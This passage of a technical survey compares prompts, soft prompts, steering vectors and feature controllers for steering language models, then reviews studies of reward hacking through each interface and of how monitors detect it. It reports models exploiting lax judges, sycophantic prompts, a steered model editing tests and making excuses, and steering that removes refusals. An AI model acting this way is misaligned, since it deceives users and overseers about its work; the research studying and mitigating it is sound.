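
A fixed direction added at the last layer can produce a much narrower range of behaviours than direct control over output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction's 4,096 numbers determine the bonuses added to the scores of all 128,256 tokens, so two tokens with similar stored vectors get nearly the same bonus. A token controller can set every bonus separately and change them all at the next step.

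The last row of the table means that directions can in principle do everything prompts can, if the controller can pick a new vector for each token. But to find the right vectors, the controller would have to run the prompt or learn to predict its effect.

### What a prefix changes in one layer

A prefix gives the later tokens something extra to attend to. Take one attention head at one position. The head gives each token $j$ of the question a positive weight $w_j$ and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values $v_j$:

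$$t = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Now add one prefix vector with weight $w_0$ and value $v_0$. Its share of the attention is $\alpha = w_0/(w_0 + \sum_r w_r)$. The prefix leaves the other weights $w_j$ alone, so every share $a_j$ shrinks by the same factor, to $(1-\alpha)a_j$. The new output is

$$t' = \alpha v_0 + (1-\alpha)\,t$$

The prefix therefore mixes a fixed vector, $v_0$, into the head's output. If the head attended to one word three times as much as another before the prefix was added, it still does. The amount of mixing, $\alpha$, can vary with the question. A longer prefix supplies several fixed vectors, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes mixed them in nearly constant proportions.

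Suppose a question has two tokens with weights 3 and 1 and values $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$. The head outputs $(3,1)$. A new task requires the opposite emphasis, which would give $(1,3)$. A prefix with weight 4 and value $(-1,5)$ takes half the attention and produces exactly that:

$$\tfrac12(-1,5) + \tfrac12(3,1) = (1,3)$$

Suppose another question has the same weights but the two values are swapped, so the head outputs $(1,3)$ and the task requires $(3,1)$. The same prefix produces $(0,4)$, which is further from the target than the output without a prefix. No prefix with a constant share can meet both requirements, because subtracting one from the other gives $1-\alpha = -1$, and the share $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1. Weight training could meet both by reversing the attention weights.

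Petrov and colleagues saw this limit in a one-layer transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Training all its weights to sort in descending order reached 85% accuracy, while training only a prefix reached 0%. Prefixes did much better when the model had already learned the skill. After pretraining on a random mixture of four tasks, including both sorting orders, a prefix could select any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a 40-layer model, a prefix combined two familiar tasks, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but reached only 1% on an unfamiliar task, replacing each number with a count of how often it occurred. In a four-layer model, a LoRA adapter with as many trained parameters as the prefix reached 92% on that counting task, so the prefix's failure was not due to its size.

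Extra layers give the prefix some influence over attention. The next layer scores how much position $i$ should attend to position $j$ by computing $t_i^\top H t_j$, where $H$ is a fixed matrix. With the prefix in the layer below, and writing $\mu$ for its fixed vector, the score becomes

$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + (1-\alpha_i)\alpha_j\,t_i^\top H\mu + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

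The third term depends on the content at position $j$, so the prefix can make this layer attend to different words. Unlike weight training, the prefix can't change $H$, which determines how the contents of the two positions interact. The formula leaves out feed-forward networks and residual connections, which give the prefix further indirect effects. *Prefix-Tuning+* (2025) reports that prefixes shift attention substantially in large modern models, and attributes their weak results to competition between the prefix and the input for attention.

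### Soft prompts that store the answer

Several theorems seem to contradict these limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) constructs a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class, given the right soft prompt. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a similar result for prefixes, in which one attention head is enough but the number of layers grows with the length of the input. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function, given the right soft prompt.

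The prompts in these proofs contain most of the information needed to produce the outputs. An attention head already computes a weighted average, so Hsu and Lai design soft prompts that make it average stored values from points near the query. Greater accuracy requires a longer prompt, larger vectors or a wider network. Petrov and colleagues' constructions also use the soft vector as a lookup table. A prompt like this for the mathematics task would have to contain answers to a great many questions, so it would not help a developer who wants the base model to work them out.

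The researchers could also choose the network for which they proved the theorems. Wang and colleagues found simple datasets that a given single layer cannot reproduce with a soft prompt of any length. The coin predictors of Genewein and colleagues had a similar limit on a task that weight training solved.

### Limits on prompts made of words

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several results about a single hard prompt shared by all the questions in a task. It measures success by the probability the model gives to the reference answers, and it allows only prompts whose length is at most a fixed power of the answer length.

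Deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer, and finding the best prompt is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of either problem quickly. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a specially built transformer, so finding the prompt solves the puzzle. This is a worst-case result, and a search program may still find a good prompt for an ordinary model quickly.

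The other results depend on the length of the prompt:

- **Short prompts.** If the answer is long enough and the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, the prompt hardly changes the average log-probability per token. Its influence fades as the answer gets longer.
- **Very long prompts.** If the prompt is far longer than the answer, it drowns out the question. Questions of the same length that end in the same token then get nearly the same answer. For $N$ such questions with different answers, the average loss is at least about $\ln N$, which is what guessing among the $N$ answers would achieve.
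- **Prompts proportional to the answer.** Some transformers escape both problems when the prompt's length stays in a fixed ratio to the answer's, but Yu and colleagues don't show that all of them do.

Controllers can do more with short prompts than the result of Yu and colleagues suggests, because the study scores each token of the reference answer as if the model had already written all the reference tokens before it. In practice, a short prompt can change the first few tokens, which then change everything after them. This is how a single word such as "Step" improved Llama's answers in the experiments of Sinii and colleagues, even though a full solution is far longer.

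Yu and colleagues also calculated how many examples are needed to guarantee that a prompt will work about as well on new questions as on the examples. This number grows in proportion to the prompt's length. A 20-token prompt with Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary needs about 199,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on new questions is within 10 percentage points of its rate on the examples. Prompt optimizers such as GEPA get useful results from far fewer examples, so the bound is very conservative.

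### Steered states that no prompt produces

There are finitely many prompts of a given length, and each produces one vector at a given layer and position. The stream could hold infinitely many different vectors there, so prompts can produce almost none of them. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely moves the stream to a vector that no prompt can produce.

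If the vector is random, the probability of landing exactly on a reachable point is zero. Most real steering vectors aren't random, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. Mishra and colleagues cover the common method, which subtracts the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. They treat the model's starting weights as random instead, and show that an exact match still has probability zero. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, ordinary random initialization, a finite amount of training and exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover the rounding that real computers do.

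An exact match is a very demanding test. A real number picked at random is almost surely not a fraction, yet there is a fraction as close to it as anyone likes. The states that prompts produce are not packed that densely, but Llama 3.1 8B has about $10^{102}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and some might come close to a steered state. Mishra and colleagues leave this possibility for future work. A prompt might also produce the same answer as steering without matching the steered state, since different internal states can lead to the same answer.

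In their own experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, removing a "refusal" direction made the model comply with harmful requests. Putting 32 or 64 examples of compliance in the prompt also overcame its refusals, but left its activations *further* from the steered ones than with no examples. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, forcing each reply to start with the word "Here" raised the rate of apparent compliance from 39.7% to 98.1%, compared with 100% for steering. They measured compliance by searching replies for set phrases, which is crude. On a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist tampering with its activations, however, forcing "Here" achieved 0% and steering achieved 91%. A prompt or a forced first word can therefore often, but not always, produce the same behaviour as steering.

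### Prompting and steering on the same tasks

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well different methods insert a concept into a model's replies. It takes 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. A language model judges whether each reply contains the concept, reads fluently and still answers the question. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if a reply does poorly on any of the three criteria.

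Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared their own method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), with earlier results on this benchmark.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| One sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Fixed direction, from a difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Fixed direction, trained on example replies (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
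| Fixed direction at every layer, trained to imitate the prompt | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR at every layer, trained to imitate the prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Prompting easily beat the earlier directions. Single features did worst, even though the concepts came from feature labels. A label describes the text that activates a feature, which may differ from the text the model produces when a controller adds that feature.

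To find out what prompting did differently, Heyman and Vandeputte ran the model on the same reply with and without the steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed the stream strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a fixed direction pushes equally everywhere. PSR therefore varies the strength from token to token:

$$x \leftarrow x + k\,\max(0,\; w\cdot x + b)\,z$$

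Here $z$ is the direction, $k$ is the overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to push given the current stream $x$. In the version in the table, training adjusts $z$, $w$ and $b$, but not $k$, to bring the steered activations close to the prompted ones.

With PSR at every layer, steering scored higher than prompting, although the 2B model's replies became noticeably less relevant to the question. Varying the strength by token explains only part of the improvement, because a fixed direction at every layer, trained in the same way, came within 0.09 points of PSR on both models. Varying the strength made more difference when the researchers steered a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B towards personality traits such as sycophancy. When the replies were as coherent as those from prompting, a fixed direction scored 50.1 out of 100 and PSR scored 74.7. With steering at every layer, the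 scores were 91.3 and 96.4, compared with 95.7 for prompting.

A steered state that matches no prompt exactly may still be very close to one. In the sycophancy experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, PSR matched the steering prompt's activations from layer 10 onward more closely than another prompt with the same purpose did.

Format instructions were harder to imitate with steering. On Gemma 2 9B, the model followed 85.7% of them when prompted and 71.9% with the best steering method. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which can be included in a prompt but can't be passed to a direction trained for "multiple sections". Steering beat prompting on two of the other three models. The best combination of the two beat prompting alone on all four models, by 7 to 24 points, usually with some loss of coherence.

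PSR starts from a prompt that already works and trains only on replies where that prompt succeeded. Its results show that directions can produce many of the behaviours that prompts can, but a controller learning from reward would have to find those directions without a prompt to copy.

### Steering only at the start

A prompt comes before the answer but influences it through to the last line. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, October 2026) examines whether steering can work the same way. It first proves that, for one attention head at one position, changing an existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token.

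The two-token example above shows how. The prefix had weight 4 and value $(-1,5)$, and the second token had weight 1 and value $(0,4)$. Replace them with a single token whose weight is $4+1=5$ and whose value is their weighted average, $(-0.8,\,4.8)$. The head's output is then

$$\frac{3\,(4,0) + 5\,(-0.8,\,4.8)}{8} = (1,3)$$

as it was with the prefix. For a steering vector to do this, it must be able to change how much attention the token receives separately from the value it contributes, which is the condition in the theorem. The match is exact for one position and for others that read the context in a similar way, and the error grows as they differ more. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, longer prompts were harder to match. Steering more tokens with the same vector made the match worse too.

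Zhu and Zhu then tried *prefix steering*, which adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last token of the question, or at that token and the next four. (It doesn't use the learned prefixes of prefix tuning.) They tested four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models on safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting answers to MATH-500 problems. Prefix steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token and reduced accuracy less. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting answers in a box. Steering was better for safety and for answers *without* a box, perhaps because an instruction alone doesn't overcome these models' tendency to box their answers.

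The formatting tasks are close to the running example. One vector at the end of the question could influence how the model presented its final answer, even after the intervening reasoning. The experiments don't show that it could improve the reasoning itself. Zhu and Zhu also couldn't tell whether the effect persisted in the model's internal state or passed through the words it had written. Either way, a controller may not need to act at every token to have a lasting effect, which would greatly reduce the number of decisions it has to learn.

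### What a steering vector changes

Steering along a direction can also reach states of little use. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week when it answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven days form a loop. Adding more and more of one vector moves the residual stream in a straight line, which cuts across the loop. If the days sat evenly on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, almost equally far from every day.

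When the researchers moved the model along such lines, its answers jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. When they followed the loop instead, the answer moved smoothly from Monday to Tuesday and onward. A controller could follow the loop if it can choose a new vector each time, but not if it can only scale a single direction up or down.

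In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether effective steering recreates the state the model would naturally be in. They gave a Qwen model examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model examples of English-to-Spanish translation. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. Adding a vector averaged from correct prompts restored much of the right behaviour. For reference, they also copied the final token's activations from a correct prompt into the model at the chosen layer and every later layer.

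| Change to the activations | Qwen, share of reference effect | Llama, share of reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural state at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the vector at its effective size | 54% | 82% |

The natural state at that layer did almost nothing by itself. The vector worked only when it was 77 times as large as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions of the same size worked at least as well as the one for the past tense, though a random direction had a much weaker effect. Llama responded only to the translation vector. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so results may differ in other settings. Neither vector came from reward training.

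They also found an edit that did change what the model was computing. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to keep a written record of a state as it applied a series of moves. Then they changed one part of the state in the model's activations without changing the written record. The model applied its next move to the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. A controller could use an edit like this to correct one step of a calculation, but the researchers had to train the model to store its state in a place they could find.

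Without such training, researchers may have little control over a model's behaviour even when they can read the relevant information from its activations. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a text maze in which it had to fetch a key and open a door. Before the model began reasoning, simple classifiers could tell from its activations whether it had the key, with 100% accuracy on unfamiliar states. Yet the researchers' edits to the activations during reasoning gave them only limited control over the next move. When they replaced the written reasoning with the beginning of the model's reasoning from another decision, its choice followed the new text. For this agent, a controller that could write part of the reasoning would have had far more influence than one limited to these activation edits.

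## How the interface affects reward hacking

To hack its reward, a controller must find a flaw in it, and the base model must carry out the behaviour that exploits that flaw. How long the hacking lasts depends on whether anyone can see and remove it. The interface can affect each of these. Researchers have directly compared prompts with weight training, but results for soft prompts, directions and features are only scattered.

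*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring compresses many qualities into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. In the mathematics task, a checker that reads only the final answer gives a score of 1 to both a sound derivation of the answer 2,500 and an invented one.

### How many candidates the controller tries

Prompt search usually scores far fewer candidates than reinforcement learning does, which might seem to make it safer. A toy model suggests that the number of candidates explains little by itself. Suppose $N$ candidates all have the same true quality, and the proxy scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the controller keeps the candidate with the highest score, that score exceeds the true quality by roughly

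$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

on average. This comes to 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 4.8σ for 100,000. (The formula runs a little high at these sizes, and the exact averages are about 2.9σ and 4.4σ.) Trying more than 300 times as many candidates therefore raises the excess by only 40% to 50%.

In this model the winner is overrated but no worse than the others, so the true reward doesn't fall. Hacking does harm when the errors favour bad behaviour. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 uses a loophole that earns a perfect score. A controller that tries 300 candidates finds it 3% of the time, and one that tries 100,000 almost always does. But the loophole's frequency depends on the controller. A language model that writes prompts might recognise the loophole and suggest it on the first attempt, while a controller that adds random vectors might never find it.

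### Which flaws get exploited

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether such rates predict reward hacking. They used GRPO to train the weights of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and another language model judged the answers. Some of these judges accept answers with no content. One of them marked a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems. For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated its *exposure* before training:

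$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step (256), $\hat{p}$ is the share of the model's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern. If 4% of answers are a lone brace, this judge gives about six false rewards per step. If 0.3% are, it gives one every two steps.

The original model almost never produced these patterns (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data. The model then learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one the judge accepted most often. The model did not exploit the patterns in three runs without the added data.

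Lyu and colleagues trained weights, so applying their result to a controller is an extrapolation. That extrapolation suggests that an interface can make hacking more likely, even if the judge stays the same, by making the pattern easier to produce. For example, one sentence in a prompt could get the base model to answer every question with a brace, while a feature controller might have no feature that does this.

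All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. When few answers in a group earn a reward, GRPO gives each of them a larger advantage. An accepted exploit received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

The KL penalty for output-token controllers also makes reward hacking a greater risk on hard questions. The best policy scales each complete answer's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. An exploit and a correct answer both earn $R = 1$, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. Suppose the base model produces an exploit 0.1% of the time. If it answers a question correctly half the time, the exploit makes up at most 0.2% of the steered answers, however small $\beta$ is. If it answers correctly only 0.01% of the time, the exploit's share can reach 91%.

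Only a controller that can reach the best policy gets this protection on easier questions. A prompt or a direction can't set the probability of each answer separately, so it may raise the odds of the exploit far above those of a correct answer.

### Prompt search and reinforcement learning on the same flawed rewards

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Caleb Biddulph and Micah Carroll gave the same exploitable rewards to the prompt optimizer GEPA and to reinforcement learning. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus rewrote the prompts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B was the base model. For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on the same Qwen model. They used three tasks:

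- **Hinted MMLU.** Half of these multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as an answer field in the question's metadata. On those questions, the reward goes to the hinted answer.
- **Targeted Sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about delusional beliefs, for example that new streetlights are watching them. Notes on past conversations show whether each user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. The reward favours agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical users a sensible reply.
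- **Word Chain.** The model links two words through common phrases, then has to list reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader reads this self-criticism, so an honest list can lower the reward.

The table shows the highest-scoring prompt for each task, or the range across the best prompts for the six kinds of hint. The hacking rate is the share of opportunities in which the base model hacked.

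| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These prompts describe the hacks openly. The Word Chain prompt instructs the model to call every link valid and never express doubt about its own answer.

To measure how visible the hacking was, Biddulph and Carroll had GPT-5 read either the optimized prompt or the written reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and decide whether the text stated the hack. They counted only cases in which the model had hacked. Among models that hacked often, GPT-5 caught more hacking from the prompts than from the reasoning on all three tasks. In Word Chain, for models with hacking rates above 60%, it caught 1% of cases from the reasoning and 93% from prompts whose optimizer had instructions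 to look for hacks.

The monitor's judgment matters more when it reads reasoning than when it reads prompts. In Targeted Sycophancy, the monitor caught 45% of cases from the reasoning of the models that hacked most. The researchers estimate that Claude Opus 5 would catch about 75%. In a sample from all three tasks, the monitor and Claude Opus 5 disagreed on 18% of reasoning texts but only 4% of prompts.

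Two people also labelled 15 prompts and 15 reasoning texts from each task, half of them from models that hacked less than 60% of the time.

| Task | Prompts that stated the hack | Reasoning texts that stated the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 15 of 15 | 11–12 of 15 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 11 of 15 | 1–4 of 15 |
| Word Chain | 7–8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The gap is smallest for Hinted MMLU because Qwen tends to mention the hint whether or not it follows it.

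The choice of tasks favours prompts. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked hacks simple enough for the model to carry out without reasoning, so it doesn't need to write them down. More complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks, often show up in written reasoning, and the researchers don't expect prompts to be any easier to monitor in those cases.

An optimized prompt also describes only the behavior that had to change. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the base model rarely criticised itself under any prompt. The optimizer didn't have to discourage self-criticism, so the prompts didn't mention the hack.

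### Whether the optimizer looks for hacks

Biddulph and Carroll tested four versions of GEPA. In three, they told the optimizer to look for reward hacks, because the frontier models had seemed reluctant to suggest them. Without that instruction, GEPA still found the hack easily in Hinted MMLU, but in each of the other two tasks, only one of nine runs produced a hacking rate above 60%. The monitor caught just 32% of the hacking produced by the prompts from the Word Chain run.

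GEPA's low rate of reward hacking might be due to the optimizer's safety training, which would be a protection that a steering vector lacks. It might also be due to a weaker search, since reinforcement learning used 20 to 160 times as many attempts as GEPA. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. If safety training is responsible, the protection might not last in an adviser trained by reinforcement learning, because the reward would favour any hack the adviser found.

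Reinforcement learning also reached higher rewards, and in two of the three tasks no prompt fully matched it. Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by using the trained model as a teacher. They showed the optimizer the teacher's answers and scores, and asked for a prompt that would make the original model behave the same way. This raised the final Word Chain reward by 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1, but made no significant difference in the other tasks. Adding the teacher's reasoning didn't reliably help.

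Developers could use this method to find out what a flawed reward has taught a model, even if they never deploy the prompt. If the prompt scores lower than the teacher, though, the teacher may have learned something the prompt leaves out.

### When the base model doesn't follow the hack

The base model may not carry out a hack even when the prompt tells it to. For one kind of hint in Hinted MMLU, the assistant has already given a wrong answer, and the user asks it not to anchor on that answer. The optimized prompts told Qwen to repeat the answer anyway, but Qwen often followed the user's request instead. Deleting that request raised one prompt's average reward from 0.69 to 0.87, with a reward of 0.98 on the hinted questions.

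Conflicts like this one also caused most of the monitor's false alarms in Hinted MMLU. The monitor correctly detected an instruction to hack, but the base model didn't reliably follow it.

A direction gives the base model no instruction to weigh against the user's request. A direction might therefore be harder for the model to resist, although nobody has tested this with these rewards.

### Deleting the hack

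Once someone has found a hacking instruction in a prompt, they can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll told Gemini 3 Pro which hack to remove and had it do this. In all three tasks, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and the model hacked less. Word Chain shows that removing a hack this way depends heavily on knowing the hack in advance.

| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
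| After optimization | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with a description of the hack | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited with only a general definition of hacking | 0.41 | 43% |

With the general definition, Gemini left in instructions such as a ban on self-criticism. It hadn't seen that the user asks for self-criticism in every question, so the ban looked harmless. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

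Phrases left in some edited prompts still caused reward hacking. One prompt called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the script's answer more often. Another told the model to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and it supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice phrases like these, but the reader may have to delete a phrase and rerun the model to be sure of the phrase's effect.

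Developers can also fix the reward instead of the controller. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, each with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most, and the pattern that came first in the original run still came first. In the other two, the rule blocked the original winner, and a different pattern took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 training steps.

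### Two optimizers on the same interface

Even when the interface is always a prompt, the amount of reward hacking depends heavily on the optimizer. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) compares its prompt optimizer with TextGrad on 148 instruction-following requests, each with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The optimizers rewrote each request to make GPT-4o meet the requirements more reliably.

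The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to find prompts that game these requirements, for example by changing "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65" or by banning words that the original allowed. GPT-4.1 voted three times on each prompt, and a prompt was flagged if at least two votes were against it. The last column is the share of requests for which all 20 test replies met every requirement.

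| Prompts | Flagged as gaming the requirements | All 20 replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |

PrefPO was flagged for gaming less than half as often as TextGrad and passed nearly as many requests. It compares replies from two prompts, then rewrites only the prompt with the worse replies. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this gives gaming less chance to build up than when an optimizer keeps rewriting a single prompt.

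The flags are only a rough measure. GPT-4.1 also flagged 12.8% of the unmodified requests, and no person checked its decisions. Some flagged changes may do little harm, since a reply with exactly 65 sentences satisfies a request for at least 50. The comparison between optimizers is more informative than either percentage.

### Over-optimization through activations

Lambert describes reward over-optimization as what happens when the reward model's score keeps rising during training while actual quality eventually falls. To detect it, researchers need a measure of quality separate from the reward, and few studies of soft prompts, directions or features include one.

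*How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?* (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a soft prompt that makes a language model produce text a detector classifies as human-written. Fooling the detector was the aim, so this was not unintended reward hacking.

The clearest measured damage came from steering features. Ferrao and colleagues' adapter reached about the same training loss as training all the weights, but it ruined the 9B model's replies. Cho and colleagues' refusal results are harder to interpret because they used the same classifier to compute the reward and to score the test.

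Strong steering along a direction can ruin the text without lowering a judge's score. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B to accept changes to itself. The model replied fluently at one strength, but at five times that strength it repeated the same question over and over, and the judge still counted the reply as showing the target behaviour. The researchers therefore also filter replies by fluency.

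*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that high steering strengths produced degenerate text for most concepts. It averages a concept score with a coherence score, which is a weak safeguard because, if both run from 0 to 100, gibberish that scores 100 for the concept and 0 for coherence still gets 50. In both studies, researchers set the strength by hand. A controller trained on the concept score alone would get no penalty for setting it high enough to make the text incoherent.

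A direction can also make a capable model hack more. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identified a direction associated with a task going badly and added it while a model worked on impossible tasks. On one task, the hacking rate rose from 41% to 75% at a low strength and to 87% when the strength was doubled, with little loss of general ability. The model edited the test and gave excuses such as a supposed typo. The researchers found this direction by studying the model's activations. A controller rewarded for passing tests might also find it, but they didn't train one.

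Steering can also suppress hacking. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) steers a model only when a monitor links the model's internal state to hacking. On 64 problems, this cut detected hacking to zero, and the model kept all 12 of its honest solutions and gained two more. Steering in the opposite direction increased hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also trains vectors to suppress hacking, using examples of reasoning in which a model commits to a hack. A developer could add such a vector to a controller that has learned to hack its reward, but neither method has been tested on such a controller.

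### Directions and sampling with the same reward model

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* comes close to comparing interfaces. It tests two methods that use the same small reward model. One picks the best of 256 unsteered answers. The other optimizes vectors that are added just before the output layer, and it also generates 256 answers per question. The table gives results for a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 questions. Divergence is the KL divergence from the unsteered model, summed along unsteered answers.

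| Method | Reward of the best answer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 ordinary answers | 8.89 | – |
| Directions, no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Directions, penalty on the size of the vectors | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Directions, penalty on their estimated effect on token probabilities | 9.60 | 47.5 |

Without a penalty, the vectors moved the model more than three times as far as the best penalized version did, but the reward model gave the unpenalized version a slightly lower score. By comparison, a standard bound limits the divergence from picking the best of 256 answers to $\ln 256 - 255/256$, or about 4.5, although this is a slightly different measure from the one used for the vectors.

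The experiment can't show whether the steering directions exploited the reward model, because that model also supplied the final scores. The steered answers were about as repetitive and as relevant to the question as the ordinary answers. That rules out obvious gibberish, but the reward model can still give a fluent answer a higher score than it deserves.

### States that no prompt can reach

Mishra and colleagues proved that adding a steering vector almost surely puts the base model in a state that no prompt produces exactly. This suggests that steering vectors may be more prone to reward hacking than prompts. Developers train and test a model on ordinary inputs, so it may be reliably honest and refuse harmful requests only in the states those inputs produce. A controller that adds vectors can push the model out of those states. The resulting text may also be unlike the judge's training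 data, and the judge's scores are least reliable on such text.

No published experiment appears to test this argument. One objection is that any text that fools a judge could also come from an output-token controller, whatever state the base model was in, because the judge reads only text. A steered state may also lie very close to one that a prompt produces, as Heyman and Vandeputte found for sycophancy. Even if vectors can reach more exploits, training still has to find them, and most random vectors are more likely to produce nonsense than an exploit.

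The argument is most convincing when the base model resists the hack. Mishra and colleagues tested a tamper-resistant Llama model. Steering usually made it appear to comply with harmful requests, but forcing the first word of its reply never did. A controller rewarded for such replies would have succeeded with steering and failed with a forced first word. However, forcing one word is a very limited use of the token interface, and a longer prompt might have worked.

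### Testing one flawed reward on several interfaces

No published study appears to have trained controllers at several of the five interfaces on the same flawed reward and measured the true reward separately. Biddulph and Carroll compared prompts with weight training, and Singhal and colleagues compared two ways of writing prompts.

An experiment that gives all five controllers the same budget, like the one needed to compare learning speeds, could fill this gap. The reward could come from a judge that accepts a lone brace as a correct answer, instead of from the rule-based checker. The checker's scores could be kept out of training and used to measure the true reward, as in Lyu and colleagues' work. Questions that the base model almost never solves would be the most informative, since hacking is most likely there.

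Before training, researchers could sample a few thousand answers under each controller and calculate the exposure of every known pattern. If exposure explains the differences between interfaces, the controllers with the highest exposure should start hacking first. If the direction controller hacked much earlier than its exposure predicted, or found an exploit that no other controller produced, that would be the first real evidence that unreachable states matter.

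## How well people can audit what the controller did

With any of the interfaces, a program can save a complete record of the tokens, prompts, vectors or features the controller used. That record may still be useless to the person reading it. Three tests show how useful it is.

- **Description.** Can a reader say what the controller did to the base model?
- **Prediction.** Can the reader say what the same action would do on a new input?
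- **Removal.** Can the reader take out one part of the control and leave the rest working?

If the controller puts "The first n odd numbers sum to n squared" before a question about the sum of the first 50 odd numbers, a reader can describe the action by quoting it, predict that it would also help with the first 80 odd numbers but not with even ones, and delete it. A vector of 4,096 numbers might produce the same answer, but a reader who saw only the numbers couldn't do any of these things.

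A log of changed token probabilities describes what the controller did well. Using it to predict the effects of later changes is harder, because a shift at one position in one answer has no obvious meaning in another, and even harmful changes can look reasonable, as they did in *Sparse but Critical*. To undo a change, an operator can restore the base model's probabilities at that position and rerun the model, but all the text after that point may change.

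These tests examine actions, not the controller that chose them. That is enough for a static setting, which involves no further choices. A policy's log records only a sample of its behavior, and the network that will choose the next action is opaque at all five interfaces.

### Prompts that people can't read

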